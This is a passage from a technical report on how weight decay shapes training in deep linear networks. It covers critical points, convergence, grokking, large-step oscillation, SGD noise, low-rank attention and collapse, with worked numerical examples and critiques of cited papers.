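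In one example, the target is a quarter turn of the plane. The network can fit it perfectly by turning the input 90 degrees, 270 degrees in the opposite direction, or either angle plus extra full turns. With weight decay, a turn of θ radians adds about λθ² to the loss when λ is small. The 270-degree solution therefore adds nine times as much as the 90-degree one, yet it remains a local minimum until λ reaches a critical value, where it merges with a saddle and disappears. Decay in this model pulls each layer towards the identity rather than the zero matrix, so the bad minima are networks that rotate the input further than necessary, not networks that output zero.

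*A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) finds and classifies every critical point for ordinary layers and whitened data, with layers of any width and a separate decay strength for each layer. If the strengths are equal, all layers have the same singular values at each critical point, and each nonzero singular value satisfies the equation for u given earlier. The results for N ≥ 3 are as follows.

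- A critical point is a local minimum if every nonzero singular value is the larger of the two solutions and the network has learned the strongest directions.
- It is a strict saddle if any singular value is the smaller solution, or if the network has learned a weaker direction in place of a stronger one.
- A degenerate saddle exists only if λ equals λ_exist for one of the directions.

For N = 2, earlier work had already shown that every critical point is a global minimum or a strict saddle.

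By this classification, for λ > 0, every saddle is strict except at those special values of λ, so training with whitened data ends at a local minimum from almost every start, at any depth. Whether this also holds without decay remained open. Decay removes the degenerate saddles, but for N ≥ 3 it replaces some of them with local minima, which attract a positive measure of starts.

Kamber and Parhi (2026) proved in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* that for whitened data and sufficiently wide layers, all global minima have the same end-to-end map, unless the target belongs to a set of measure zero. That set includes targets with a signal exactly at λ_global, where keeping and dropping the direction give equal losses. Their formula for the λ above which the global minimum is zero agrees with λ_global after accounting for how they scale the penalty. They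 write it as λ/N per layer, so their threshold for N = 3 and a signal of 1 is 1.19, three times the 0.397 given here.

They also proved that, except for those exceptional targets, each layer has the same norm at all global minima. In a chain of numbers, all global minima then have the same Hessian eigenvalues, so they are equally sharp. Without decay, the global minima (√2, √2) and (100, 0.02) differ in sharpness.

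Global minima can still form continuous families, because rotating the hidden units changes neither the map nor the penalty. Penalizing each weight by a different amount removes this symmetry. *Complex Critical Points of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Bharadwaj and Hoşten, 2023) builds on a theorem that all critical points are isolated for almost every such choice of penalties. Zero is a critical point for any choice of penalties.

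### How fast training reaches its limit

Away from the special values of λ, convergence is exponential in its final stage. *Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2026) proves this for gradient descent with suitable step sizes, assuming whitened data and hidden layers at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. The paper shows that near every critical point, not only near global minima, the distance to the nearest critical point is at most a constant times the size of the gradient. A tiny gradient there therefore means that the weights are close to a critical point.

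The bound fails exactly when λ equals some η_j for two layers, or equals the λ_exist of some direction for three or more. For example, suppose a two-layer network has a target of λ times the identity, and both layers equal x times the identity. The distance to the only critical point, zero, is proportional to x, but the gradient is proportional to x³. In this case, p shrinks like 1/t.

For three layers with η = κ = 1, the barrier and the nonzero minimum merge at u = 0.63 when λ = λ_exist. If the weights start equal and above 0.63, they converge to this point, and their distance from it shrinks like 1/(1.5t). If λ is slightly larger, the critical point disappears, but the gradient near u = 0.63 is still small. At λ = 0.4735, only 0.001 above the threshold, the weights spend roughly 100 time units near 0.63 before falling to zero, so a run stopped during that time appears to have settled at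 a nonzero map.

At λ_global the two minima have equal loss, but each keeps its own basin of attraction and its exponential rate of convergence, so nothing similar happens there. When λ = 0.42, a three-layer network that starts with every weight at 1 ends with the product of its weights near 0.453, even though its final loss is 0.521 and the loss at zero is 0.5.

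## What happens when weight decay is weak and training is long?

With weak decay, a deep network trains in the same two stages as a single layer. It first fits the data almost as it would without decay, and the time this takes depends on the strength of the signal. Decay then removes what is left of the initial weights over a time of order 1/λ, which can completely change the predictions on new inputs.

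### How the initial weights fade

Let G_i be the gradient of the squared error with respect to layer i, so that dW_i/dt = −G_i − λW_i. Multiplying by e^(λt) gives d(e^(λt)W_i)/dt = −e^(λt)G_i, and integrating from 0 to t gives

W_i(t) = e^(−λt)W_i(0) − ∫₀ᵗ e^(−λ(t−τ)) G_i(τ) dτ.

The weights are therefore a sum of the initial weights and all past gradients, and each term shrinks exponentially with age. With λ = 0.01, a gradient's contribution halves every 69 time units. For gradient descent with step size η, powers of 1 − ηλ replace the exponentials.

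Every row of the first layer's gradient is a linear combination of training inputs, so once the initial term has faded, the first layer no longer responds to unseen directions. Weight decay also shrinks the contributions of old gradients, so a weight can stay nonzero only if new gradients replace them. The gradient would be zero at a perfect fit, so training with decay stops slightly short of one.

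### A two-layer example

The earlier network f = v(a·x_1 + b·x_2) now has one training example, with input (1, 0) and target 2, and starts from a = v = 0.1 and b = 3. Without weight decay, its map ends at (2, 4.24). With weight decay λ = 0.01, a and v stay equal, and their product p satisfies dp/dt = 2p(1.99 − p). The data contribute no gradient to b, so b = 3e^(−0.01t).

| Time t | Prediction for (1, 0) | b | Prediction for (0, 1) |
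|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 2.97 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 2.94 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 2.91 | 4.10 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 2.71 | 3.83 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 1.10 | 1.56 |
| 460 | 1.99 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Limit | 1.99 | 0 | 0 |

The network does most of its fitting in the first two time units, but b takes about 460 to fall to 1% of its initial value. From t = 4 on, the training error is constant to three decimal places. If training stopped at t = 10, the network would be much like the one trained without decay.

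The stages separate this way only if the network fits the data faster than weight decay shrinks the weights. With three or more layers, small initial weights can shrink to zero before the network fits anything, as the previous section showed.

### Deep networks with random initial weights

*Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Laus, Parkinson and colleagues, 2025) proves that both stages occur in deep networks with standard random initial weights. In an inverse problem, the network must reconstruct a signal from its measurements. Each input is a vector of k measurements, and the target is the signal they came from, a vector of d > k entries. All the signals lie in an unknown subspace of dimension r. A fixed matrix maps each signal to its measurements and nearly preserves the length of every signal in the subspace.

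The training inputs therefore span only r of the k measurement directions. Noise in new measurements has components along the k − r unseen directions, so the network's response to these components affects its test error.

The loss is the one used in this report. Let h be the width of the hidden layers, and let σ_min and σ_max be the smallest nonzero and the largest singular values of the matrix of training signals. The theorem sets λ = γσ_min²√(k/d), where γ is at most 1 and controls the accuracy, and allows step sizes η up to k/(Nσ_max²). The width must be at least of order d times the stable rank of the signals (a smoothed version of the rank, at most r), times a polynomial in the depth and in σ_max/σ_min. With high probability, the following then holds:

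- In the first stage, each step multiplies the training error ‖WX − Y‖ by at most 1 − ηNσ_min²/(32k), until the error is below 80γ/N times ‖Y‖. The number of steps this takes grows only like ln(1/λ).
- In the second stage, which lasts until step T = 2k·ln(h)/(ηλ), the training error stays below a constant times γ‖Y‖.
- At step T, the network's response to any unseen input of length 1 is at most a constant times h^(−3/2).

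The constants are loose, since the first bound allows an error as large as the targets unless γ is below N/80. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, whom Laus and colleagues cite, had earlier observed that networks trained with decay perform best after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, which is the same order as T.

In the proof of the last bound, the first layer's response to unseen directions shrinks by a factor of exactly 1 − ηλ/k at each step, and the upper layers stay too small to make up for this. The k appears because the proof expresses each layer in units of its initial weights, which amounts to taking smaller steps in wider layers. Since h is much larger than k, the upper layers barely shrink before step T. With one step size for all layers, decay would shrink the upper layers as fast as the first wherever the data did not counteract it.

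The theorem covers a finite time and doesn't give the limit of training. Laus and colleagues write that they cannot prove the error stays small for all iterations. A simpler argument gives a weaker guarantee for later times. Under gradient flow, the loss never rises, so after the first stage the error term can't exceed the loss at the end of that stage. That loss is mostly the penalty (λ/2)Σ‖W_i‖², so for a given network and initialization, a small enough λ rules out a later collapse to zero. But the sum of squared weights grows with the width, which makes this bound much looser than the theorem's.

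The theorem also compares test errors with and without decay. If each new measurement contains independent noise of standard deviation ν, then with small γ and large h the reconstruction error is at most of order ν√r. Without decay, once the network fits the training data closely, the error is at least of order

ν(√(d(k−r)/k) − √r),

because the random initial response to the unseen directions never fades and passes the noise on to the output. For signals with 200 entries, 100 measurements and a subspace of dimension 5, these expressions are 2.2ν and 11.5ν, leaving out constants that the theorem does not specify. In an experiment with these dimensions, five layers and width 400, the network trained with decay was clearly more robust to noise.

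One further experiment varied the depth and another varied λ. Both used 1,000 training signals with 64 entries in a 4-dimensional subspace, 32 measurements, width 1,000 and a step size of 0.1. In the first, with λ = 0.0001, the training error relative to ‖Y‖ fell to similar levels at all depths, then rose and levelled off at about 20λ, or 0.002. The response to unseen directions faded faster in deeper networks. In the second, with three layers, the error levelled off at about 10λ, so stronger decay gave a worse fit, but it also removed the response to unseen directions sooner. In a third experiment, with 128 measurements of signals with 256 entries, changing the dimension of the subspace from 2 to 32 made little difference to either rate.

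The layer equation suggests why depth helps, which the theorem doesn't explain. Every layer shrinks at rate λ, so decay alone shrinks a product of N layers at rate Nλ. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives the same factor for any network whose output scales as a fixed power of its weights. In the example with a, b and v, the prediction for (0, 1) shrinks only at rate λ, because fitting the data keeps restoring v. In a wide network with random weights, most hidden directions contribute little to the fitted map, so fitting the data doesn't restore the weights along them and all N layers shrink there together.

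### Drifting along the set of solutions

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, described the second stage for general loss functions. They assume that the run without decay stays bounded and ends on a smooth set of minima, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction that leaves this set. As λ goes to zero, the run with decay follows the run without it over any fixed period. At times of order 1/λ, it instead follows gradient flow on ½Σ‖W_i‖², restricted to the set of minima and starting from the point where the run without decay ends. The switch happens after a time of order ln(1/λ).

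Weight decay constantly pushes the weights in the direction −W_i. If this push starts to move them off the set of minima, the much stronger gradient of the data loss pulls them back. Nothing opposes the part of the push along the set, so the weights drift along it in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) shows this in a single layer with three weights, trained on the input (1, 1, 1) with target 3. From every starting point, the weights first reach the plane of exact fits and then move straight across it to a point near (1, 1, 1).

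In the two-layer example, the minima form the surface va = 2, where b can take any value. Since a and v start equal, only b drifts. If they had started unequal, they would also move along the hyperbola va = 2 towards (√2, √2).

When some outputs are missing, the drift also changes the map's predictions for them, because weight decay on two layers penalizes the map's nuclear norm. Boursier and colleagues tested this by completing a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with half its entries observed. The two factors had inner dimension 10 and started at standard Gaussian values, with λ = 0.001. By about t = 1, the network fitted the observed entries, but all ten singular values were large and the other entries were wrong. From about t = 100, seven singular values decayed towards zero and the other three approached their true values. By about t = 10,000, the network had recovered the matrix.

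Boursier and colleagues' theorem can describe this run's drift towards low rank but not its arrival there, because the solutions of a matrix completion problem form a smooth set only when degenerate points are excluded, and these include low-rank factors. They leave the degenerate points to future work.

### Late generalization

Grokking, described earlier for a single layer, can also occur in deep linear models because of this slow drift. Boursier and colleagues know of no way for grokking to occur in regression without weight decay. Once the network fits the data, the gradients vanish, so without decay the weights would stop moving.

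Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, had already proved that grokking happens when the initial weights are large. The weights start at α times a fixed direction chosen so that the initial output is zero, and the weight decay λ shrinks like a power of 1/α as α grows. For a long time the weights stay close to αe^(−λt) times that direction. They shrink a great deal, but while they remain large, tiny changes in direction are enough to fit the data, and the network is in the kernel regime. This regime ends when αe^(−λt) falls to about 1, at time ln(α)/λ. Shortly afterwards, the weights come close to a stationary point of their norm among exact fits.

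The earlier example with two hidden units that cancel at the start shows the transition exactly. One output weight starts at −α and the other five weights start at α, and the training example has input (1, 0) and target 2. With decay, the map at time t is almost the same as the map a network without decay would reach from initial scale αe^(−λt). The table uses α = 10 and λ = 0.001.

| Time t | αe^(−λt) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
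|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.68 | 0.999 |
| 2,000 | 1.35 | 0.967 |
| 2,303 | 1.00 | 0.910 |
| 3,000 | 0.50 | 0.623 |
| 4,000 | 0.18 | 0.255 |
| 5,000 | 0.07 | 0.095 |

The prediction for (1, 0) stays between 1.999 and 2 throughout. The fall from 0.9 to 0.1 takes about 2.6/λ time units for any large α, and the delay before it lasts ln(α)/λ. The transition that Lyu and colleagues prove to be sharp is therefore sharp only relative to the delay, and noticeably so only when ln(α) is large.

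In their matrix completion experiment, the target was a rank-1 matrix, a 97 × 97 multiplication table scaled to entries between 0 and 1. The network was trained on 5% of the entries. In the kernel regime, a network that starts at a multiple of the identity fills every missing entry with zero. With α = 10, λ = 0.0001 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent fitted the observed entries in about 10 steps, but the test error dropped only after about a million. For comparison, ln(α)/λ corresponds to 230,000 steps.

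For matrix completion, Lyu and colleagues also proved that gradient flow started from a slightly perturbed identity matrix converges to a global minimum of the loss with weight decay. The proof assumes that the true matrix has low rank and is not dominated by a few rows, and that enough entries are observed. The distance between this minimum and the true matrix is at most of order √λ, up to factors that depend on the true matrix.

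Weak decay can also make good predictions worse, as it can in a single layer. Lyu and colleagues call this misgrokking and produced it in a classification task with a diagonal network. Test accuracy reached 100% and later fell to nearly 50%, on data they chose to suit the kernel solution rather than the sparse solution that decay favours.

*Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) shows that, with weight decay, several common optimizers besides plain gradient descent, including AdamW and Muon, also shrink the weights geometrically once the training gradients are small.

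### Switching decay off

If decay stops at time T, its effect lasts. By then, the first layer's response to unseen directions has shrunk by a factor of e^(−λT) and the imbalances between layers by a factor of e^(−2λT), and training conserves both afterward. A network trained without decay would have the same conserved quantities if all its initial weights were multiplied by e^(−λT). In the example with λ = 0.01, stopping decay at T = 230 leaves b at 0.3. The other two weights then grow slightly until the fit is exact, and the map ends near (2, 0.42), as it would without decay if the initial weights were ten times smaller.

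For some models the two end points agree exactly. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2025) extends the mirror-flow argument to penalties that vary over time. Training without decay minimizes a function R among the exact fits, and adding decay makes R change during training. The form of R at any moment depends on the past only through the accumulated decay ∫λ dt. If decay stops at time T and training then reaches an exact fit, that fit minimizes R as it was at time T. The paper also gives conditions under which training converges after decay stops.

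For the two-layer diagonal network with w_i = u_i² − v_i², the product u_iv_i stays at α² without weight decay, and decay shrinks it to α²e^(−2∫λ dt). R therefore becomes the function for an initial scale of αe^(−∫λ dt), and as this scale shrinks, R moves from the sum of squares towards the sum of absolute values. The table shows this for the earlier example with input (1, 2) and target 1, starting at α = 1 with λ = 0.1.

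| Decay | Final map |
|---|---|
| None | (0.199, 0.400) |
| Off after 23 time units | (0.067, 0.467) |
| Off after 46 time units | (0.007, 0.496) |
| Never off | (0, 0.4875) |

Constant weight decay gives an exact zero, but the model then predicts 0.975 instead of 1 for the training example. Switching the decay off restores the exact fit and keeps most of the sparsity.

The theorem requires the model and the penalty to commute, in the sense described earlier for mirror flows. Fully connected networks generally do not meet this condition. Deeper diagonal networks of the form u^(2k) − v^(2k), with k above 1, meet it only if the penalty uses the same higher powers of the weights, so the theorem does not cover them under ordinary weight decay. A higher-power penalty can also shrink the range of maps the network can reach, which may make the data harder to fit.

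Jacobs and colleagues tested the idea on a matrix-sensing problem with a sparse true matrix. A two-layer model recovered the matrix after they switched decay off. A single-layer model with a penalty on absolute values did not, and it moved towards the solution with the smallest sum of squares after the switch. They also fine-tuned an image classifier on ImageNet for 300 epochs and switched decay off halfway. Its validation accuracy could be more than 1% higher than with constant decay, at a similar ratio of nuclear norm to Frobenius norm in the attention layers. The classifier does not strictly satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so this result supports the theory only indirectly.

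### When weak decay differs from no decay

In a single layer, the unseen part of the initial weights disappears if t goes to infinity before λ goes to zero, but it remains if λ = 0 from the start. Boursier and colleagues' results give a more general rule for deeper models. The slow drift starts at the point where training without decay ends. If the drift converges to a strict local minimum of the norm on the set of solutions, training with decay ends there in the limit of small λ. Otherwise, they prove only that the possible limits are stationary points of the norm. The two orders of limits therefore give the same weights only if training without decay already ends at a point where the drift would stop.

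| Model and start | λ = 0 | t → ∞, then λ → 0 |
|---|---|---|
| v(a·x_1 + b·x_2), from (a, b, v) = (0.1, 3, 0.1) | map (2, 4.24) | map (2, 0) |
| Two cancelling hidden units, α = 10 | map (2, 1.000) | map (2, 0) |
| Diagonal network, α = 1 | map (0.199, 0.400) | map (0, 0.5) |
| Two-layer chain with target 2, from (100, 0.02) | map 2, weights (100, 0.02) | map 2, weights (1.41, 1.41) |

In the last row, only the weights differ. This is typical when the training inputs span the input space and no outputs are missing, because there is only one least-squares solution. If a run without decay reaches that solution, a run with small enough λ gets close to it. The loss of the run with decay is then of order λ and cannot rise afterwards, but losing a singular direction would raise the loss by a fixed amount. Decay can therefore rebalance the layers but cannot remove a direction, even with three or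 more layers.

When outputs are missing, the order of the limits can change the rank of the solution. In Li and colleagues' 4 × 4 completion problem, training without decay from a tiny start approaches a rank-1 matrix with nuclear norm 20,002. With decay and a full-width factor, every local minimum is global, and training reaches one from almost every starting point. As λ goes to zero, the nuclear norm of these minima approaches 400, the smallest of any completion. No rank-1 completion has a nuclear norm below 20,002, so in this problem training with weak decay ends at a solution of higher rank than training without decay.

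## Do the limits survive finite steps, noise and nonlinear layers?

Most of the results assume infinitely small steps, gradients computed from all the training data, and linear layers. The limits usually still hold when the steps are finite but small. Large steps can prevent training from converging, and the noise from small batches makes the zero solution harder to avoid. In nonlinear networks, weight decay also lowers the rank of the weights and can drive them to zero, but there is little evidence that getting stuck at zero causes ordinary training failures.

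### Steps that are too large to converge

Gradient descent with step size η generally cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η. For a single layer with whitened inputs, this limits η to at most 2 for any target, but with more layers the limit depends on the solution.

Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, work this out for square layers, whitened inputs and no weight decay. If the target map has largest singular value σ_1, its flattest factorization is the balanced one, with sharpness Nσ_1^(2−2/N). Gradient descent therefore cannot settle at any exact solution if

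η > 2/(Nσ_1^(2−2/N)).

For σ_1 = 10, the limit is 0.1 with two layers, 0.031 with three and 0.0032 with ten.

Each singular direction has its own step-size threshold, given by the same formula with σ_i in place of σ_1. When the step size is just above that threshold, the network's singular value in that direction alternates between one value below σ_i and one above it, while the weaker directions converge. In one experiment, a three-layer network learned a 50 × 50 matrix with singular values 10, 9.5 and 9. The thresholds were 0.0309, 0.0331 and 0.0356, and the number of directions that kept oscillating rose from one to three as the step size passed these values. The theorem assumes that the network's singular directions already match the target's.

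A chain of two weights with target 1 has its threshold at step size η = 1. With η = 1.1 and equal weights, the product ends up alternating between 0.66 and 1.25. Above about η = 1.24 this cycle becomes unstable and longer cycles replace it, followed by chaos at still larger η. Ghosh and colleagues find the same progression in deeper networks.

Oscillation also removes the imbalance between layers, which gradient flow conserves. In a two-weight chain with target s and product p, each step multiplies w_1² − w_2² by exactly

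1 − η²(s − p)².

The imbalance keeps shrinking while the error persists, by 20% every two steps in the example with η = 1.1, and stops changing if training converges and the error goes to zero. Ghosh and colleagues prove a similar result for deeper networks that start small enough. Lowering the step size after a period of oscillation lets training settle near the balanced solution, even without weight decay.

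### Weight decay and large steps

Weight decay makes a single layer less stable at large steps and deeper chains more stable. Suppose the input is 1 and all N weights equal u at a nonzero minimum. The curvature in the direction that changes them all equally is

Nu^(2N−2) − (N−2)λ.

Decay raises the curvature for a single layer, where it is 1 + λ, but lowers it for two layers with target s, where it is 2(s − λ). The two-layer curvature falls because decay shrinks the weights, and in a product each weight's curvature depends on the size of the others. With target 2, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the step-size limit from 2 to 1.33 for a single layer, but raises it from 0.5 to 0.67 for two layers.

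When the steps are small enough, finite-step training with weight decay has the same kind of limit as gradient flow. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori, 2025) proves this for a classification loss and step sizes of at most 1/H, where H bounds the curvature. At the limit, all layers have the same norm, and in a deep linear network with one output, every layer has rank at most one.

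Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that a nonlinear network's sharpness typically rises during full-batch training until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there while the loss continues to fall unevenly. Researchers call this the edge of stability. At large steps, a deep linear network's oscillations can continue indefinitely because it has no poor local minima to jump between, whereas a nonlinear network can often move to a flatter region. Both kinds of network can stay below the edge if the task is simple. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network on 100 or 200 images from CIFAR-10, its sharpness never reached 2/η, but with more than 1,000 images it did.

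Weight decay adds λ to the curvature, so the sharpness of the loss without the penalty should hover at 2/η − λ. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. In convolutional networks, sharpness stayed near the expected level and decay damped its oscillations. In a fully connected network with η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, sharpness settled near 80 instead of the predicted 99.98. The loss still rose and fell between steps, so the lower sharpness did not mean that training had left the edge of stability.

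Their explanation resembles the calculation for the chain. Decay moves the weights towards zero, which lowers the sharpness in the fully connected network. Once this effect outweighs training's tendency to increase sharpness, the sharpness settles at a lower level. In the convolutional networks they measured, the effect stayed too weak to do this.

### Noise from small batches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so its gradients are noisy. In *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, Wang and Jacot (2023) study SGD on linear networks with weight decay and at least two hidden layers. They prove that SGD has a positive probability of jumping from a minimum of higher rank to one of lower rank, and zero probability of jumping back. They also observe such jumps in experiments.

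Training can lose a direction through an unlucky series of batches. In matrix completion, each batch contains only some of the observed entries. If the entries that support a weak direction are absent for long enough, decay shrinks that direction below the barrier described earlier, and later batches can't restore it.

Once the weights are close enough to zero, batch noise cannot move them away from the zero solution, because the earlier bound on the norm m of the largest layer also applies to single batches. If B is the largest signal in any batch and m is below about λ/B, a three-layer network shrinks at every step, whichever batches are drawn. The noise multiplies the weights, so it vanishes as they do.

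Ziyin and colleagues mention that noise of this kind can make a two-layer network converge to zero even when zero is a saddle. Suppose two equal weights are near zero, and each batch multiplies them by either 1.9 or 0.3 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.1, so full-batch training would move them away from zero. But one step of each kind multiplies the weights by 0.57 in total, so over a long run SGD almost surely shrinks them to zero.

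### Reported escapes from zero

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) reports jumps in the opposite direction, from lower to higher rank. The experiments trained three-layer linear networks of width 10 on whitened data with signals of 0.9 and 0.8, using weight decay λ = 0.32, a step size of 0.08 and batches of 64 from 512 examples. Networks started from random weights reached rank 2 in about 10 epochs (passes through the data). A network left at rank 1 by earlier training with stronger decay took about 5,500 epochs at λ = 0.32 to reach rank 2. A network starting from zero took more than 7,000 epochs to reach rank 1 and more than 10,000 in total to reach rank 2.

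They model SGD as Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow plus random noise of fixed strength, set by a temperature. This temperature is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. The logarithm of the escape time should grow in proportion to the barrier height divided by the temperature. They measured the average escape time from rank 1 at five step sizes between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 runs each. A straight line fitted the logarithms closely, with R² = 0.991.

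The two papers conflict about SGD. Wang and Jacot analyse the actual steps, and say that the one-way jumps they find cast doubt on continuous approximations of SGD. In the Langevin model, the noise doesn't vanish at zero, so it can carry a network over any finite barrier in either direction. Each result can hold for its own kind of noise, but mini-batch noise does vanish at zero. Even if some batch in Ersoy and Wiesner's setting had a signal of 2, every network with m below about 0.16 would shrink towards zero. A network that had converged to zero could not leave under the training they describe, so the escapes from zero need another explanation.

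Their numbers also disagree with the formulas. At λ = 0.32, they describe rank 2 as the global minimum and put the barrier for the weaker direction at a singular value of 0.41, with a height of 0.003. Solving their equations gives a barrier at 0.09 with a height of 0.028. The penalty also exceeds this direction's λ_global of 0.295, so the reported jump to rank 2 would end at a loss 0.020 higher than if the direction were dropped. The figure caption gives λ = 0.03 instead, and at that value rank 2 would be the global minimum.

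The slope of the fitted line implies a barrier of 0.15. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference from 0.003 to the network's many other dimensions. But in the formula they use, those dimensions add a constant to the logarithm of the escape time, which would shift the line without changing its slope.

Another run, with 25 training examples and λ = 0.0025, reproduced the usual grokking curve, and test error fell sharply after about 1,500 epochs at rank 1. A batch of 64 would contain all 25 examples, so there would be no sampling noise unless the batches repeated examples. Such a delay can occur without noise. With a step size of 0.1, a leftover weight of about 0.01 in each layer is above the barrier of 0.003 and would take roughly 1,500 full-batch steps to grow.

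### Grokking in nonlinear networks

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, found that the rank of individual weight matrices falls in networks that grok. If grokking were an escape from a low-rank state, the rank of the network should rise when its test accuracy does. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to add numbers modulo 97. Every transformer fitted its training data within 250 steps, but test accuracy reached 95% only after 6,500 to 21,000 steps. The effective rank of one central weight matrix dropped by about 60% overall, and it fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%.

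This agrees better with the slow drift after fitting than with an escape over a barrier, but the low rank doesn't seem to cause the better predictions. Limiting the rank of this matrix from the start didn't make grokking come earlier on average, and limiting the rank of the input embedding prevented it in 15 of 20 runs.

Changing the decay strength also has roughly the effect expected from the drift. The main transformer runs used λ = 1 and a step size of 0.001, so decay acts over about 1/(ηλ) = 1,000 steps. At λ = 0.1 this becomes 10,000 steps, and none of the three networks grokked within 25,000 steps. Three runs with λ = 0.3 also failed to grok.

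A second architecture, a network with one hidden layer trained with squared error, grokked without decay after about 12,700 steps. In the main runs, which used weak decay, training accuracy was still only about 98% at step 8,000, so the network was still fitting its data when its predictions started to improve. The result without decay therefore may not contradict the argument that gradients vanish once a regression model fits its data.

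The effect of the initial weights also fades in some nonlinear networks. Suppose two networks learn tasks whose inputs are nearly orthogonal. With enough weight decay, each network stops responding to the other task's inputs, so adding their weights gives a network that can do both tasks. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori prove this for deep linear networks and for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The effect of the initial weights shrinks as e^(−λt). Their experiments with fully connected ReLU networks partly confirmed the prediction.

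### Lower rank in attention layers

A transformer's attention layers let each position in a text draw on others. They multiply a key matrix by a query matrix, and a value matrix by an output projection, with no nonlinear function between the two matrices in each product. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove that the two-layer result about the nuclear norm applies to such products under any differentiable loss. Under gradient flow with bounded weights, the penalty on the two factors approaches a nuclear-norm penalty exponentially fast, so weight decay favours low rank long before training converges.

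They trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens (words or word pieces), and varied the decay in the attention layers separately from that in the fully connected layers. More decay in the attention layers lowered the rank of both products. The table gives test perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

| Decay on fully connected layers | Attention decay 0 | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
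|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

The best weight decay for the attention layers was 0.1 in every row, but the decay on the fully connected layers mattered more. GPT-3 and Llama 2 also used 0.1. In the trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the paired attention matrices are close to balanced, as the theory predicts for training with decay. So a normal amount of decay noticeably lowers the rank of the products of these paired matrices without bringing them close to collapse.

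Regression networks show a similar effect. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) trained eight-layer fully connected networks and ResNets on tasks with one to four outputs. In the layers nearest the output, almost all the variation in the hidden units lay in a subspace with as many dimensions as the targets. They report that this requires weight decay.

### Strong decay and collapse

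*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) increased weight decay in four kinds of nonlinear network until the weights collapsed. An image classifier trained by SGD on CIFAR-10 used λ = 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. An image generator, a speech recognizer and a language model, all trained with AdamW, used 0, 0.1, 1 and 10. Stronger decay lowered the effective rank of the weight matrices, and too much drove their norms towards zero. How much was too much depended on the task and the architecture. Moderate decay sometimes improved performance, but performance collapsed when the rank became too low.

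Ziyin and colleagues observed the ResNet18 collapse mentioned earlier when they compared the network with linear models on CIFAR-10. A trivial model, which ignores its input, would be right 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. A deep linear network of similar depth also fell to this accuracy as weight decay increased, while linear regression never did. They conclude that weight decay is a major cause of various kinds of collapse in deep learning.

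These sweeps don't test whether networks get trapped at zero. In a deep linear network, strong enough decay makes zero the global minimum, so training that ends there has minimized the penalized loss. Zero is a bad local minimum only at intermediate decay, where training can end there even though a nonzero solution has a lower penalized loss. Hysteresis would be stronger evidence of trapping. A trapped network should stay at zero after the decay is reduced, while the same network trained from a new initialization at the reduced decay should learn.

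The linear theory also suggests that the trap is small under ordinary conditions. With three layers, a signal of 1 and λ = 0.001 in an averaged loss, the barrier is at about 0.001 per layer. Standard random layers start at a size near 1, since they roughly preserve the length of a typical vector. For width 512, Ziyin and colleagues' estimate implies that standard initializations fail only when the signal is well below 0.00004, though they note that some real tasks, such as predicting financial prices, have extremely weak signals. Depth reduces the margin, because the barrier rises to 0.42 for ten layers and 0.87 for fifty.

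The theory describes some nonlinear networks reasonably well near zero. A smooth function such as tanh is almost linear for small inputs. In tests with one hidden layer, the tanh network's loss closely matched the linear model's, while the loss with ReLU units matched on only one side of zero.

The barrier also depends on the optimizer. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so small gradients still produce full-sized steps. As Mehendale and Chopra describe, this stops only when the estimate falls below a small constant, typically 10⁻⁸. For three equal weights with target 1 and λ = 0.1, the barrier is at 0.1 for plain gradient descent and, ignoring momentum, near 10⁻⁹ for AdamW. A decay of 0.1 is therefore much less likely to trap a network with AdamW than with gradient descent.

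AdamW can still collapse the weights in another way, by limiting their size. The gradient changes a weight by at most about η per step while decay removes ηλ times the weight, so no weight can stay much larger than 1/λ. This limit is 10 for λ = 0.1 but only 0.1 for λ = 10, the strongest decay in Yunis's experiments.

### Residual layers

Many modern networks use residual layers, which add their result to their input, so a layer whose weights are zero passes its input on unchanged. The attention layers that Kobayashi and colleagues study are residual.

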